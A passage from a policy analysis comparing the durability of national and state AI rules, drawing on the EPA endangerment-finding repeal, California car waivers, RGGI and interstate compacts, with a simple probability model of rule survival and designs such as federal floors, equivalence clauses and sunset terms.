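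Federal policy kept changing. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) lists another executive order in June 2025, an action plan in July and a new federal AI program in November, all before the December order against state laws. Meanwhile, California and New York adopted the same computing threshold. A developer that had built a system in 2024 to track its training runs for the federal government could use it for California in 2026.

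An executive order is the easiest kind of national rule to reverse, so it is not a fair test of how stable a statute would be. The Clean Air Act is a better test, because its main provisions have stood since 1970. In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health. The act requires EPA to limit vehicle pollutants that it judges dangerous, so this endangerment finding became the legal basis for national greenhouse gas limits on cars. In February 2026 the agency repealed both the finding and the limits, although Congress had not changed the relevant provisions. Chemnick (2026) reports in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* that EPA's central argument was that the act gives it no role in controlling emissions that warm the planet.

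Opponents of EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding filed the first lawsuit on February 18 in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the court set dates for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments (Menton, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). In July about 20 of the states challenging the repeal asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo part of its analysis. By mid-August the court had still not scheduled the main briefs (Watts Up With That?, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026).

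Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the judges of stalling until a Democratic president can reverse the repeal in 2029. He has no direct evidence of their motives, but the timing makes another reversal possible even if the judges are not stalling. A carmaker planning its 2030 models cannot tell whether a national limit will apply to them.

The states cannot easily fill the gap, because Congress revoked California's newest waivers for car standards in 2025. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies in state court for billions of dollars over climate change, but the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that regulating greenhouse gas emissions is EPA's job. The Court scheduled the case for the first day of its October term. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told Chemnick that the department could still argue that the Constitution itself leaves such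 matters to the federal government, but that the repeal had weakened its position.

An administration that disliked the duties in a federal AI statute could interpret them narrowly, stop enforcing them or, under the FRONTIER Act, raise their thresholds, while the clause overriding state law remained in force. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the thresholds into the statute and making the override lapse whenever the federal duties do.

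### One rule or ten

A simple calculation shows how much difference the number of rules makes. Suppose every AI rule, national or state, has an even chance of surviving the next few years. With one national rule, the share of the country that the rule covers will be either 0 or 1. Ten states of equal size, each with its own rule, could end up covering any number of tenths. The average is one half in both cases, but the spread is different. If *p* is each rule's chance of surviving, *n* the number of states and *ρ* the correlation between any two rules' fates, the standard deviation of the share covered is

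√( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n* )

| Arrangement | Standard deviation of the share covered | Chance that no rule survives |
|---|---|---|
| One national rule | 0.50 | 50% |
| Ten states, independent | 0.16 | 0.1% |
| Ten states, correlation 0.5 | 0.37 | 25% |

The last row assumes a 50% chance that a single event, such as a Supreme Court ruling, decides the outcome for all ten rules together, and that otherwise each state's rule survives or fails independently. Other kinds of correlation would change the 25% but not the 0.37.

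Assuming that each state's AI laws survive or fail independently makes a system of many state rules look more predictable than it is. The White House is campaigning against all of these laws together, and one act of Congress could override several at once. When states copy one another's laws, they make life easier for companies, but they also make the laws easier to defeat with one argument. Still, the laws' fates are clearly not perfectly correlated, since xAI's lawsuits have gone differently in Colorado, Minnesota and California.

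A national rule could also have a better than even chance of surviving. It would need about an 84% chance to match the correlated states' 0.37, and a 97% chance to match the independent states. A statute passed with votes from both parties might well reach 84%. Biden's order fell far short of that, and the endangerment finding lasted sixteen years before EPA repealed it.

The calculation leaves out differences in size between states, which make a few states matter much more than the others. If one state had half the market and nine others shared the rest equally, the standard deviation for independent states would be 0.26 instead of 0.16. The calculation also treats all rules as equally good, so a weak rule that survives counts as a success.

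More importantly, spreading authority across the states does not make any one state's law more reliable, even though it makes the national total steadier. A lender that operates only in Colorado, and the people who apply to it for loans, face an even chance that Colorado's rule will survive, whatever happens in the other nine states.

A frontier developer is in a different position because it sells one model everywhere. It has to meet a safety-reporting duty if even one large state's law survives. With three such laws, each with an even chance of surviving, the probability that at least one does is 87.5% if the outcomes are independent and about 69% with the correlation above, compared with 50% for a single national rule with the same odds. The developer can therefore be more confident that it will have to report incidents but less sure which version of the duty will apply, though that uncertainty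 matters little while the state laws stay as similar as they are now.

### Designs that reduce conflict

Congress and the states do not have to choose between one rule and fifty, and several ways of dividing authority already have a record.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, so both federal and state rules can protect people. If each rule has a 50% chance of surviving, independently of the other, there is a 75% chance that at least one remains. The federal minimum wage has worked this way since 1938. It last rose in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and about 30 states now require more, so workers there did not have to wait for Congress to get a higher minimum.

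If EPA goes ahead with its planned repeal of the carbon limits on power plants, states will still be able to limit those emissions themselves, which they cannot do for cars. But a federal minimum that states can exceed does little for a company that objects to the cost of following different rules, so the industry has reason to oppose one.

**A waiver for one leading state.** In 1967 Congress allowed California to set its own car standards under a federal waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that carmakers had wanted national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own, and would accept two standards but not more. The arrangement was fairly predictable for about forty years, and EPA has granted more than a hundred waivers. It first refused one outright in 2008, and every change of party in the White House since then has brought a reversal. A waiver limits the number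 of rules to two, but each new administration can reverse the last one's decision. If Congress wanted to let California lead on AI, it could write the permission into the statute so that no agency could grant or withdraw it.

A state law can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, as California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does for incident reporting. The state's emergency-services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by telling the office that it will follow the federal rules and doing so. If it breaks those rules, it also breaks California's law. If the federal rules stop being equivalent, the office must withdraw the designation, and the state's own duty applies again.

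This design removes the duplicate work while keeping the state rule in reserve. It covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish a safety framework for California. Someone also has to judge what counts as equivalent. Congress has passed no reporting law for the office to designate, so the clause has not been used. California's data-breach law has had a narrower version for more than a decade. A hospital that gives patients the notice required by federal health-privacy law meets the state's rules on what the notice must contain. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its ceiling intact, the clause in SB 53 would probably have no use, because developers would not have to send California any reports.

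Proposed overrides of state AI laws became shorter, from ten years in 2025 to three in the June 2026 draft. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long, noting that the public had not yet seen ChatGPT three years before he wrote. He suggests two years might work for narrow categories of law.

Congress has a mixed record with deadlines like these. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years. It renewed the ban repeatedly, let it lapse twice and made it permanent in 2016. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, expired on September 30, 2025, during a budget fight. Congress revived it six weeks later, for less than three months. The June AI draft would have extended the cybersecurity act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*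 (2026).

If a rule has an expiry date, companies know when it may change but not what will follow. An expiry date still makes some sense for an override of state AI laws, because it forces Congress to look again at a technology it cannot predict. But states would have to decide whether to keep their laws while the override lasted, and developers would have to guess which of those laws would come back into force.

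**Agreements between states.** The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in which northeastern states jointly limit carbon from power plants, began operating in 2009 with ten members. The states hold joint auctions where plants buy allowances for the carbon they emit. The initiative is looser than a compact because each state adopts its own version of a model rule and can leave by repealing it.

Three states have tested how firmly the initiative holds its members:

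| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| New Jersey | Left at the end of 2011 under Governor Chris Christie; returned in 2020 under his successor |
| Virginia | Joined in 2021; left at the end of 2023 under Governor Glenn Youngkin; a judge ruled in 2024 that he had lacked the authority to withdraw |
| Pennsylvania | Adopted the rule in 2022, but courts blocked it; repealed it in November 2025 as part of a budget deal |

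Each of these moves followed a change of governor or a fight with the legislature. Yet the other nine founding members stayed, and the auctions continued. A power company in New York could plan around the cap throughout, while one in Virginia could not. This roughly matches the calculation for states whose decisions are only loosely linked.

A formal compact binds its members more tightly, but perhaps less than it appears to. New York and New Jersey formed one in 1953, with the consent of Congress, to fight organized crime on their docks. New Jersey later decided to leave, and New York sued to stop it. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed New Jersey to withdraw because the compact did not address withdrawal. States could make an AI compact more dependable by requiring two years' notice before a member leaves, which would give developers time to prepare.
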